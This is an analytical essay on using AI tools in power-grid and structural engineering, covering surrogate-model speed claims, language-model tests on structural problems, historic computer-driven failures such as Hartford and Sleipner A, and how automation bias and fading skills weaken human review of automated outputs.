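The US Department of Energy (DOE) launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade, partly through AI. DOE's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets the goal of making power grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving cost and reliability by at least 10%, but it gives no test results.

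Dario Gil, who directs the mission, offered a more specific example in POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. Brookhaven National Laboratory is developing a surrogate called GridFM that is meant to calculate power flows 100 times faster. Gil described a study of the Texas grid with 2,000 nodes, more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 possible faults, and ten daily patterns of demand in five-minute steps. A day has 288 such steps, so the study needs

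1,000 × 4,000 × 10 × 288 ≈ 11.5 billion calculations

Gil rounded this to 10 billion, and said that conventional methods would take 20 years and GridFM should take two months.

The two-month figure is roughly 20 years divided by 100, so it looks like a projection from the speed-up, not a measured run. The 20-year figure works out at about 63 milliseconds per calculation, a plausible speed for a single processor. The calculations don't depend on one another, so 1,000 such processors could finish in about a week without AI. GridFM could also run on many processors and might still need much less computing, but a utility should compare it with conventional calculations on the computers it would actually use. The test network may not be a real grid, since Texas2k, a synthetic network, has the same nominal size.

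Brookhaven's target is more ambitious than Gil's example. According to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*, DOE awarded the project $14.2 million over three years to build a system that can run a billion simulations a day. At that rate, the Texas study would take about ten days. Several partner utilities supply operating data, which should eventually provide a better test than a synthetic grid.

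MIT, one of those partners, is also working with ERCOT on machine learning for connection planning, as Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves*. No speed-up figure from the ERCOT work appears to be public for comparison with Brookhaven's.

Faster calculations won't shorten the wait for a grid connection by the same factor, because much of that wait isn't spent on calculations. US generation and storage projects that began operating in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Gil said grid operators report that 80% to 90% of applications are deficient. DOE is developing software agents to help applicants correct their applications before submission, which might let studies start up to a year sooner.

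Duke Energy uses AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare data and run grid studies. AWS says some data preparation now takes hours instead of about two weeks. The utility's existing physics software still does the calculations and its engineers make the decisions, so they don't need to test the accuracy of a surrogate model. They do need to check that the agent loaded the right version of the grid model, because the software will correctly solve whatever case it receives, even if it is the wrong one.

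### Why errors near a limit matter most

A surrogate can have a small average error and still be wrong about whether the grid is stable. When a power line has negligible resistance, the power it carries is

P = Pmax × sin δ

where δ is the angle between the alternating voltages at its two ends, and Pmax depends on those voltages and the line's reactance. The table assumes that Pmax is 1,000 megawatts.

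| Power to be sent | Angle |
|---|---|
| 500 MW | 30° |
| 510 MW | 31° |
| 990 MW | 82° |
| 1,000 MW | 90° |
| 1,010 MW | No solution |

An extra 10 megawatts increases the angle between the two ends of the line by less than one degree at 500 megawatts but by eight degrees at 990. At 1,010 megawatts, the two ends can't stay synchronized. A physics program would normally fail to find a solution there, which would alert the engineer. A surrogate trained only on solved cases would still return a plausible angle, perhaps 88°. Real grids have to operate well below this limit so that they can survive a fault, but the same problem arises at the lower limit.

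Suppose a surrogate model is usually within 20 megawatts when it estimates how much load a connection point can take. If a project needs 100 megawatts and the grid has room for 400, that error makes no difference. But if the grid has room for only 90, the model may estimate 110, and the engineer may approve a connection that makes the grid unstable. Most test cases will probably resemble the first, so the average error mostly measures performance on cases where errors are least likely to affect the decision.

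*Learning a Non-linear Surrogate Model for Multistage Stochastic Transmission Planning* (2026) had a related problem. Few of its training cases required the grid to disconnect customers, although those that did are the most expensive, at an assumed 15,000 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. To address this, the paper put a proportionate share of them in both the training and validation data, which makes the test fairer but doesn't add examples. Engineers can generate more by running the physics program on more cases near the limit, but a maintenance department with too few examples of broken transformers doesn't have that option.

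It is also useful to test how the surrogate's errors affect later results. *Surrogate Modeling of Interconnector Flows* (2026) estimates electricity flows between European countries, feeds them into a model of one country's power system, and compares the results with those of the full European model. An error in a flow matters if it changes what the planner would build or run, which prediction error alone doesn't show.

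The safest way to use a surrogate is to send every case near a limit back to the physics program, but this reduces the speed-up. If the surrogate is s times faster and engineers recalculate a share f of the cases, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1/s + f)

If a surrogate is 100 times faster and engineers recalculate 5% of cases, the whole study is only about 17 times faster. On Gil's figures, the Texas study would then take over a year, instead of two months without the recalculation, unless the utility used more processors. The speedup is still large, and an engineer could defend the results much more easily. Engineers would also need to recalculate a sample of the cases that looked safe, as they would when screening outages.

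### Language models on structural problems

A language model can attempt a whole design task from a written brief. It has to extract the spans, supports and loads, choose the clauses of the design code that apply, calculate the forces, compare them with the strength of each member, and draft the result. An early mistake affects the later steps, so a model that misreads how a beam is supported can do all the later arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

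The published tests mostly cover the calculation stage. In April 2025, *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* tested several models on 20 structural word problems and found that GPT-4o did best. Instructions on how to reason through the problem improved the results considerably.

*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (July 2025) tested LLaMA-3.3 on eight beam problems. The researchers repeated each problem to see whether the answer stayed correct, and varied the loads and supports. The model had a qualitative grasp of structural mechanics, but it was not reliable or adaptable enough for engineering work. Performance improved significantly when the model wrote a program for an agent to run instead of producing the numbers as text. Running code prevents many arithmetic errors, but the program can still describe the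 beam incorrectly.

By March 2026, *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) had reported over 90% accuracy on 20 frame problems, using several agents that divided the work. Realistic structures are harder because they can need hundreds or thousands of modelling steps, and errors accumulate. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of an error-free structural model is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. For a 90% chance after 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to fall to about one step in 10,000.

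GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 are now old, and current models may well do better on the same problems. But the problem sets are small and consist of analysis problems with known answers, so high scores would be weak evidence that a model could pick the right clause from a design code or notice that a brief omits the wind load, and no evidence about electrical design. A model with 90% accuracy would also get about one frame in ten wrong, and nothing in its output would show which one.

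### Hartford and Sleipner A

Engineers trusted plausible computer results long before language models existed. The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars. It collapsed under snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, about six hours after more than 5,000 people had watched basketball beneath it. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* notes that the snow weighed only half what the designers had allowed for.

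The designers had used an extensive computer analysis, but it applied the roof loads to a simplified model of the frame. According to ASCE (2020), the American Society of Civil Engineers, investigators found some bars in the top layer overloaded by more than 800%. These bars were in compression, and a slender bar in compression bows sideways, or buckles, long before the steel itself is crushed. The load at which a straight bar with pinned ends buckles is

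P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the distance between the points that hold the bar in place. If a designer counts on a brace halfway along a bar and the brace is missing, L doubles and the bar can carry only a quarter of the load. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, drawing on the investigation report, explains that diagonals braced the top bars in the interior of the roof, but that nothing stopped those along the edges from bending out of plane.

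An engineer with a drawing and a calculator could have checked this by finding the most heavily loaded bars and measuring the distance between their real braces. A fourfold loss of strength would not explain the whole overload, so there must have been other errors too. But finding that a bar had a quarter of its expected strength would have been reason enough to stop and look for other errors.

The Hartford Civic Center roof sagged up to twice as far during construction as the computer had predicted, which was another warning, but the designers dismissed the difference as normal. In a structure that still behaves elastically, twice the predicted deflection means roughly twice the load or half the stiffness, and either would have made the analysis unsafe. Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, blame overconfidence in computer results for much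 of the failure. A surrogate model trained on that analysis would have reproduced its errors, and might have scored very well when tested against it.

Sleipner A was a North Sea gas platform with a base made of tall concrete cells. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord as a test when a cell wall cracked and the base sank. The loss was about $700 million. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF investigated and traced the failure to a finite-element analysis, a method that divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. The pieces were too coarse and badly shaped where certain walls met, and the program underestimated the shear force there, which tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, by about 47%. The steel reinforcement at those points was also poorly anchored. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure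 at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65 metres.

A rough check needs only the water pressure. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater presses on each square metre with about 650 kilonewtons. If a strip of wall one metre high spans 4 metres between supports (a round number for illustration), with water on one side and an empty cell on the other, the water pushes on it with 2,600 kilonewtons. Each support takes half, so the shear at each end is about 1,300 kilonewtons. A program with Sleipner's error would give about 690. The real walls were more complicated than this strip, but a rough estimate is enough for an engineer to notice that the program's figure is too low by nearly half.

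### A hand check and its limits

The same reasoning gives one of the most common hand checks in structural engineering. A simply supported beam rests on a support at each end and is free to rotate there. If it carries a uniform load w over a span L, each support pushes up with wL/2. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest at midspan. There the support's push acts at a distance of L/2, and half the load acts against it at an average distance of L/4, so the moment is

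M = (wL/2 × L/2) − (wL/2 × L/4) = wL²/8

For a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre over 8 metres,

M = 10 × 8² / 8 = 80 kNm

The table shows what this would reveal about a program or language model that analysed the same beam. The row on load factors assumes that 6 of the 10 kilonewtons per metre come from permanent weight and 4 from people and furniture. Engineers in Europe commonly multiply these by 1.35 and 1.5 when checking strength, which raises the load to 14.1 kilonewtons per metre and the moment to 113 kNm.

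| Error | Computer's maximum moment | Does the check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Span read as 8 feet | 7.4 kNm | Yes |
| Ends treated as fixed against rotation | 53 kNm | Yes |
| Wrong code clause, so no load factors | 80 kNm | Only if the engineer applies the factors |
| Load of 10 should have been 15 | 80 kNm | Only if the engineer works out the load separately |
| Sideways buckling ignored | Correct | No |

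The check is good at catching errors in units, span and support, which change the answer by a large factor. It can't catch a mistake that appears in both the engineer's calculation and the computer's. If the engineer copies the load from a language model's draft and gets 80 kNm, this confirms little more than the multiplication, so the load should come from the drawings and the design code.

The check also cannot find a failure mode that nobody calculated. A steel beam with an unbraced top edge may twist and buckle sideways at a bending moment well below the one that would make the steel yield. The calculated moment would be correct, but the beam could still fail for lack of a brace, as the bars at Hartford did. The engineer has to list the ways the member could fail before looking at the computer's list.

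No single formula gives every bending moment in a large frame, but an engineer can still check that the upward forces at the supports add up to the total weight, and can estimate the load on a column from the floor area it carries. Power grids allow fewer such checks. An engineer can confirm that generation equals demand plus losses, and can solve a small network by hand, but neither check will show whether a surrogate model's estimate of a stability limit is off by 20 megawatts.

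## Why people come to rely too much on automated tools

Engineers can catch a program's errors by checking its results by hand, but only if they keep doing so after the program has been right for a year. People check less the longer a tool has been reliable, and those who stop doing the work themselves get worse at checking it.

Suppose a failed meter leads a control-room tool to wrongly recommend switching off a power line. A second meter shows that this would overload the neighbouring line. One operator sees that reading and follows the recommendation anyway. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. Another operator never checks the second meter because the tool has been reliable for months. Researchers call this complacency, although an operator with five other jobs may be dividing attention sensibly. A third might realise that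 the recommendation is wrong but be too out of practice to work out a better one. Even a well-practised operator cannot run the grid without the tool if the utility no longer has the staff, displays or procedures to do so.

Each of these causes needs its own remedy. A display that highlights conflicting readings may help operators who don't check for them, but it won't teach anyone to plan switching by hand, which takes practice. Only management can keep enough trained people on staff.

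### What a reviewer lets through

If a tool errs in a share e of cases and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, then

share of outputs with an undetected error = e × (1 − c)

If a tool gets 2% of its outputs wrong and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, 0.2% of all outputs are wrong and get through. If the reviewer starts deferring to the tool and catches only 50%, that share rises fivefold to 1%. The table applies these rates to a company that reviews 10,000 outputs a year.

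| Tool's error rate | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 20 |
| 2% | 50% | 100 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.4% | 50% | 20 |

Even if a vendor halved the tool's error rate, the company could end up with more undetected errors than before because reviewers were paying less attention. To make up for that drop in attention, the error rate would have to fall to a fifth of its original level. Reviewers probably pay less attention as errors become rarer. A reviewer who checks 50 outputs a day sees about one error a day at a 2% error rate, but only one in 100 working days at 0.02%, and it is hard to keep looking for something that rare.

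Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. If two people each caught half the errors independently, together they would still miss 50 of the 200, more than one careful reviewer would miss. They also may not work independently, since each has a reason to assume that the other will check properly.

Careful review takes time that companies would like to save. *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering* (Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes) draws on interviews, surveys and journals from 17 American civil engineers with up to ten years' experience. One engineer said that reviewing AI's work took as long as doing the work without AI, and so preferred to do it without AI. If that engineer is right, a company can save time with AI only by reviewing its work less carefully. Another engineer's organisation discouraged the use of AI because people accepted its answers without double-checking. These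 are the opinions of a small group, and the study did not measure how well they reviewed AI's work.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose an engineer's time costs $150 an hour, a careful review takes an hour and a quick one takes ten minutes. The quick review saves $125. If it also cuts the catch rate from 90% to 50%, an extra 0.8% of outputs will contain an undetected error, so it pays only when such an error costs less than

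$125 / 0.008 ≈ $15,600

A wrong beam size or relay setting could easily cost more than that. A clumsy sentence in a progress report won't.

Reviewers can also run out of time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. Engineers could similarly spend most of their time on results near a limit or outside the training data, but this works only if the tool makes mistakes where they expect it to. The senior engineer who checked the chatbot's specification also concentrated on the places where mistakes seemed most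 likely, but the chatbot had altered the standard text.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

A tool can recommend the wrong action, or it can fail to warn that a line is about to overload. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues treat these as separate problems, linking wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. They studied how people respond to a tool's first failure after a run of correct results. This is a sensible choice because people will be more careful after seeing the tool fail, and on a power grid the first failure may be the one that causes the damage.

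The distinction matters for the approval steps that companies use as a safeguard. A person who approves maintenance tickets can reject a bad one, but there is no ticket to review when the tool misses a fault. In the fleet of 10,000 transformers with 50 failures a year, the model gave no alarm for ten of the failures, so even a perfect approver would catch none of those ten. To find such faults, someone has to check a sample of the transformers that the model rates as healthy.

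*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of earlier experiments, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A test in which engineers only watch a new tool may therefore overstate how well they will monitor it in use. In a real disturbance, an operator will also be answering phones, acknowledging alarms and talking to crews.

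People struggle to monitor automation even when they have nothing else to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which little happened. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a attempted solution that produces the opposite of what its designers intended. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on those people to notice when the automation fails.

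Since people can't watch for rare events, companies install alarms. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system isn't working. This became a practical problem in the 2003 blackout, when alarm software failed. A quiet alarm screen looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the software has stopped. A utility can have a separate program send a test alarm every few minutes and sound a horn if the test alarm doesn't arrive. The old remedy was to make operators write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

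Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a controller runs a transformer's cooling fans faster whenever the oil gets hotter. As the transformer deteriorates, the fans speed up and the temperature hardly changes. An operator who watches only the temperature sees nothing wrong until the fans reach full speed, after which the oil may heat up quickly. Displaying the fan speed would reveal the trend weeks earlier. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and advised against designing them to get worse gradually.

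Her most awkward point is that when a computer considers more factors than an operator can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. For a switching recommendation, the operator can repeat the N-1 analysis instead of relying on an impression, but there is no equally good check on a prediction that a breaker will fail next month.

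### A control room with and without AI advice

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people with and without AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They report 47 participants, although their group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48. Both groups had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. One group also had a box in which an AI system named the cause of a developing fault, sometimes before any alarm, and suggested what to do. When participants had to set a controller by hand, the box usually gave the exact value.

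Each participant worked through three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the hardest, a temperature control failed and set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator made the repair.

| Measure | Group with AI advice, compared with the other group |
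|---|---|
| Time to first action and to recovery | Shorter |
| Agreement with the action in the operating manual | Closer |
| Alarms, and process diagrams opened | Fewer |
| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situational awareness | Lower |
| Overall performance | Lower |
| Final condition of the plant | About the same |

Situational awareness means knowing what the plant is doing and what it is likely to do next. Eye-tracking showed that the participants with AI advice looked mainly at the suggestion box rather than the procedures. They seem to have worked faster but learned less about the plant, as one would expect when people monitor less. During the flood of alarms, they found it hard to follow the suggested values precisely and to recover the plant.

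Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that the AI system increased situational awareness, but their own comparison of the groups shows a decrease. They also define the overall performance score in two different ways, in one place by recovery time, on which the AI group did better, and in another by how correctly participants stabilised the plant. They compare the groups using averages on a common scale, without significance tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

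The experiment also provides little evidence about automation bias. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as the best available, and the scenarios did not include a deliberately wrong one, so nobody had to choose between bad advice and a gauge that contradicted it. The scenarios were also shorter than Bainbridge's half-hour, and far too short for anyone to lose a skill. A more relevant test for a utility would give operators a few weeks of good recommendations and then, on a simulator, a plausible bad one.

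Within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions more closely tended to score better on one measure of situational awareness, the opposite of what the difference between the groups would suggest. Perhaps those who understood the plant recognised good advice. The result may also be a coincidence. Abbas and colleagues compared dozens of pairs of measures and highlighted correlations stronger than 0.4. Among 25 people, about one in 20 pairs of unrelated measures would correlate that strongly by chance.

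Advice from automated tools can still help operators. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a tool to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. The tool reduced their errors and their decision time by 25%. A utility might reasonably accept some loss of awareness for that gain, provided someone has checked what happens when the tool is wrong.

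### Skills that fade

Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly from one level to another with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. She argues that an expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a beginner. Such an operator also can't tell whether an unexpected reading means that the plant is faulty or that the last adjustment was clumsy. Operators have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

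The studies behind this account compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following the same people as their skills declined, so a utility can't use them to determine how many months without practice are too many. Still, the general claim that skills decline without practice is hard to doubt. Bainbridge asks readers to consider any subject they passed an exam in at school and have not thought about since.

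Operators get less practice as a tool improves. Suppose ten operators plan 1,000 switching changes a year, or 100 each. The utility installs a tool that produces a usable plan in 98% of cases. Each operator now works out only two plans a year by hand, and they are likely to be the two hardest. If a better version of the tool succeeds in 99.8% of cases, each operator plans one change every five years. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A company that bought the tool to save money may not have budgeted for that training.

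Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the system. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the 2021 grid competition, an agent's call for help counted even if it came only ten minutes before a blackout. A grid operator who had been following events might manage with that much warning, but one who had left the tool running alone for several hours would probably struggle.

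Bainbridge noticed in 1983 that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. The same applies to engineering offices. A senior engineer who has sized hundreds of beams will see that a result of 7 kilonewton-metres is absurd when the correct value is 80, but a graduate who has only approved a program's results may not. Several engineers in Volpe and colleagues' study worried about this kind of dependence.

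*Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper, describes both this loss of proficiency and a problem that practice can't fix. If AI tools come to exceed human expertise in some task, even a fully trained person may be unable to judge their work. The tools that grid operators have reported using aren't yet that capable. The problem could arise sooner in mathematics-heavy analysis, where engineers would have to test the result instead of following the method.

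### Losing the ability to work without the tool

Most control systems let a person switch off the automation. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion piece in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, separates this human override from operational fallback, the ability to carry on afterwards. The switch is a poor safeguard if operators no longer practise the task and the procedures assume that the tool is available, because switching it off then just removes something they need.

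A utility can come to depend on an automated tool through a series of individually reasonable decisions, without anybody deciding that it should. For example, a utility installs a tool that plans maintenance outages, and the four people who used to plan them check its work. Two of them retire, and the utility doesn't replace them because the other two can keep up. Later it stops paying for the old planning software. After five years, the two who remain could still plan outages by hand, but they couldn't do the work of four and no longer have the software.

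Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The two remaining planners would be in this position if the utility named them as its safeguard. They argue that to intervene effectively, people need to understand enough to see that action is necessary and have enough control to take it. The paper's framework is partly a response to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. It covers many fields and its main worked example is a hospital scan, so engineers will have to fill in the details for a grid. It is also a proposal, without a trial showing that organisations that follow it catch more errors.

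RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) describes a shortage of people who know COBOL, an old programming language that many American government systems still use. Introductory courses rarely teach it because people have considered it obsolete for decades. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Although no AI was involved, the case shows that systems can stay in use long after the people who understand them have become scarce.

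Forecasts can do similar damage before a tool works. RAND notes that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, advice that looks premature a decade later. If a utility followed such advice in its control room, the harm would appear slowly. If 40 operators have 30-year careers, about 1.3 retire each year. A utility that stops recruiting for five years will be nearly seven short, and if new recruits then take three years to train, the gap will reach almost 11, over a quarter of the staff. Much of what those operators know was never written down, so the utility can't close the gap quickly by paying more.

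RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers, with paid training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, written procedures, regular recertification and drills. It compares the reserve to a backup generator, which looks like a waste of money until the power fails. The comparison is imperfect because a generator is fairly cheap to keep and easy to test, while a reserve operator needs regular practice on the current grid. The proposal doesn't include a cost estimate for that practice.

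### Dependence across whole sectors

A utility that loses its own tool may be able to borrow staff or information from a neighbour, unless the neighbour has lost the same tool. In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that dependence on AI is growing across American critical infrastructure faster than the ability to protect against its risks. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would increase the dependence and leave people fewer chances to intervene in time or to reverse course.

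They also point out that power companies may need AI tools, which themselves need data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A large blackout could therefore disable a utility's recovery tool just when operators want to use it. Engineers can ask whether any tool meant for emergencies would still run if the grid around it were dead.

Sharing a supplier makes simultaneous failures much more likely. Suppose ten utilities each run their own tool, and each tool is down 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 0.01¹⁰, which is negligible. If all ten rent the tool from one cloud company that fails only 0.1% of the time, each utility has a more reliable tool than before, but all ten lose it at the same time for about nine hours a year. Pendleton and colleagues warned about this concentration in a 2024 paper on cloud companies,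 and say that several large outages have since shown the risk to be real.

The paper's comparison with the internet is fair. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, partly because the connections are so hard to undo. The paper's claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid is less well supported. The lists PJM and ERCOT published in 2024 and 2025 included a few forecasting tools in service and many experiments, and an operator could run the grid without any of them. If that is still roughly true, it supports the argument for acting early, since it costs utilities less to keep their manual procedures than to rebuild them.

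### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a tool too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. They found that trust, workload and risk all affect whether people use automation, but individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict what any one person will do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connected this with the operators' pride in their skill, and manual control also kept them in practice.

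A reviewer who rejects correct outputs creates errors. If a share f of the correct outputs are overruled and replaced with wrong ones, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

With the tool wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer who catches 90% of those errors, an f of 2% gives

0.2% + 1.96% = 2.16%

This is slightly worse than having no reviewer at all. Most outputs are correct, so even a small tendency to overrule correct ones can cancel the benefit of catching nearly every mistake. The calculation assumes that every unnecessary correction does harm, which is too pessimistic when several answers are acceptable.

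Disuse is a particular danger in predictive maintenance, because even a useful model can raise mostly false alarms. Crews in the transformer example found about 12 healthy transformers for every one that was going to fail. A supervisor who got tired of the false alarms might drop the model's list and choose transformers at random. The same 538 inspections would then find about three failing transformers instead of 40. If the supervisor kept half of the model's list and chose the rest of the transformers at random, crews would find about 21.

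| How the utility chooses 538 transformers | Failing transformers found |
|---|---|
| The model's list | 40 |
| Half from the list, half at random | About 21 |
| At random | About 3 |

An experienced supervisor would do better than chance, and may have knowledge the model lacks, such as which substation floods. The utility can record whether the supervisor or the model chose each inspection and what the crew found. Comparing their success rates after a year gives a better basis for trust than the memory of a dozen wasted trips.

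### Remedies

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have engineers decide before they see the tool's answer. An engineer who has already written down 80 kilonewton-metres will notice if the program prints 53. Deciding first also keeps engineers in practice, but they have to do the whole job each time. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Deciding first therefore suits a design office better than a control room in an emergency. Engineers can also do it for only a sample of outputs. If engineers at the company with 10,000 outputs a year work out a random 5% of them independently, they will do 500 calculations and should find about ten of the tool's errors. The company can also use the results to estimate the tool's real error rate.

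The evidence for explanations is weaker than their popularity suggests. In Abbas and colleagues' study, participants who found the AI easier to understand had better situational awareness, but they may have understood the plant better to begin with. Bainbridge argues that operators who disagree with a computer need to be able to trace its reasoning, even if this requires a slower or less efficient method. This takes more than a chart of the most influential inputs, because the operator has to be able to follow the calculation step by step and find the point of disagreement.

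A company can measure its reviewers' attention by planting errors in the work they review. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. If the reviewer finds only ten, the rate is 50% and the interval is about 27% to 73%. Twenty errors are barely enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who has begun to defer to the tool, and the company would need more to detect a smaller decline. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a misplaced decimal point is easier to spot than a plausible clause from the wrong design code.

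Bainbridge objected to making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The objection is strong in a control room, where a planted error might also lead to a real switching mistake. It is weaker in a design office if the reviewers know that some errors are planted and somebody removes them all before the documents go out.

To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that would be too risky, she recommended simulators. A very basic simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but to learn fast reactions they need one that closely matches the real plant. One planned switching change a week would give each operator in the earlier example about 50 a year, compared with two under the first version of the tool. Bainbridge based these suggestions on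 reasoning and did not test them, so how much practice is enough is a matter of judgement.

Training can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to practise general strategies for diagnosing problems. She also doubted that written procedures could handle surprises, since companies train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her criticism to the field's usual remedies, including training, procedures and design, any of which can make a problem worse. For example, a new checklist gives a busy operator one more thing to look at.

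Some protections don't depend on anyone's attention. In Abbas and colleagues' system, one model learned the exact setting for a controller. Experts built a second model from physical equations to calculate an acceptable range. If the learned value fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range. A program that blocks a grid controller's unsafe commands works similarly. Bainbridge also supported wiring the most important displays directly to the plant, so operators would still have them if the computer failed.

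A company that plans to fall back on its operators when an AI tool fails needs to test them with the tool off. The Mail & Guardian article suggests that control rooms occasionally work with part of their AI unavailable, to learn which decisions become slower, which need extra approval and which operations have to stop. A grid company could start on a simulator, then try it on a quiet day with the tool running in another room in case of trouble. It should measure how long operators take without the tool. If they need 40 minutes to produce a safe switching plan by hand, and an overloaded line can wait only 15, the company can't count on them as the backup for that emergency. It would have to run the line with more spare capacity, or install automatic protection that works without the tool.

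## How to validate an AI tool before and after it is put to work

Testing operators with an AI tool switched off shows whether they can manage without it. Before anyone relies on the tool, the utility also needs evidence of how often it is wrong and in what conditions. An engineer can gather and use that evidence in ten steps:

1. Define the decision and the permitted conditions of use.
2. Rank the consequences of each kind of error.
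3. Obtain evidence from the supplier.
4. Test the tool on later periods and unseen sites.
5. Test it on rare and faulty inputs.
6. Run it on live data without acting on its output.
7. Set limits and a fallback.
8. Approve it for the stated use.
9. Monitor it.
10. Repeat the tests after each update.

The engineer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because it is tempting to set them just below whatever the tool achieved.

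### The decision and the cost of an error

Suppose a utility wants a model to choose which of its 10,000 transformers to inspect. The engineer would write down which types of transformer and what range of loads and weather the model may be used for, which sensors must be working, how old a reading may be, and who decides on each inspection. Outside those conditions, staff would go back to the existing method.

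A model that is accurate enough to use for adding inspections may still miss too many faults to use for cancelling them. If the utility keeps its inspection schedule and uses the model only to add visits, a missed fault leaves it no worse off than before. If it also cancels visits to transformers with low scores, the model may miss a fault that the old schedule would have caught.

A tool can also be accurate and still fail at its job. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, divides performance into availability, accuracy and speed. In one of its examples, a battery has to respond within one second but the data take five seconds to get through the system, so a more accurate model wouldn't help.

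Stewart and colleagues also rated how much harm AI could do in different uses. They took ten weaknesses from a list by OWASP, a software-security organisation, and considered how each could affect the grid. Their criteria included the size and length of an outage, the chance of injury, the damage to equipment, and how hard it would be for people to understand the system afterwards. They separately rated the consequences of doing without AI.

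| Use | Consequence if the AI goes wrong | Consequence of doing without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Locating faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

These ratings support using AI to locate faults more than using it to control the grid autonomously. But they are qualitative judgements, and Stewart and colleagues warn that the same use may be moderate on one system and high on another. OWASP's list consists mostly of deliberate attacks, such as feeding a model false sensor data, so it gives little weight to ordinary problems such as repairs that hide failures.

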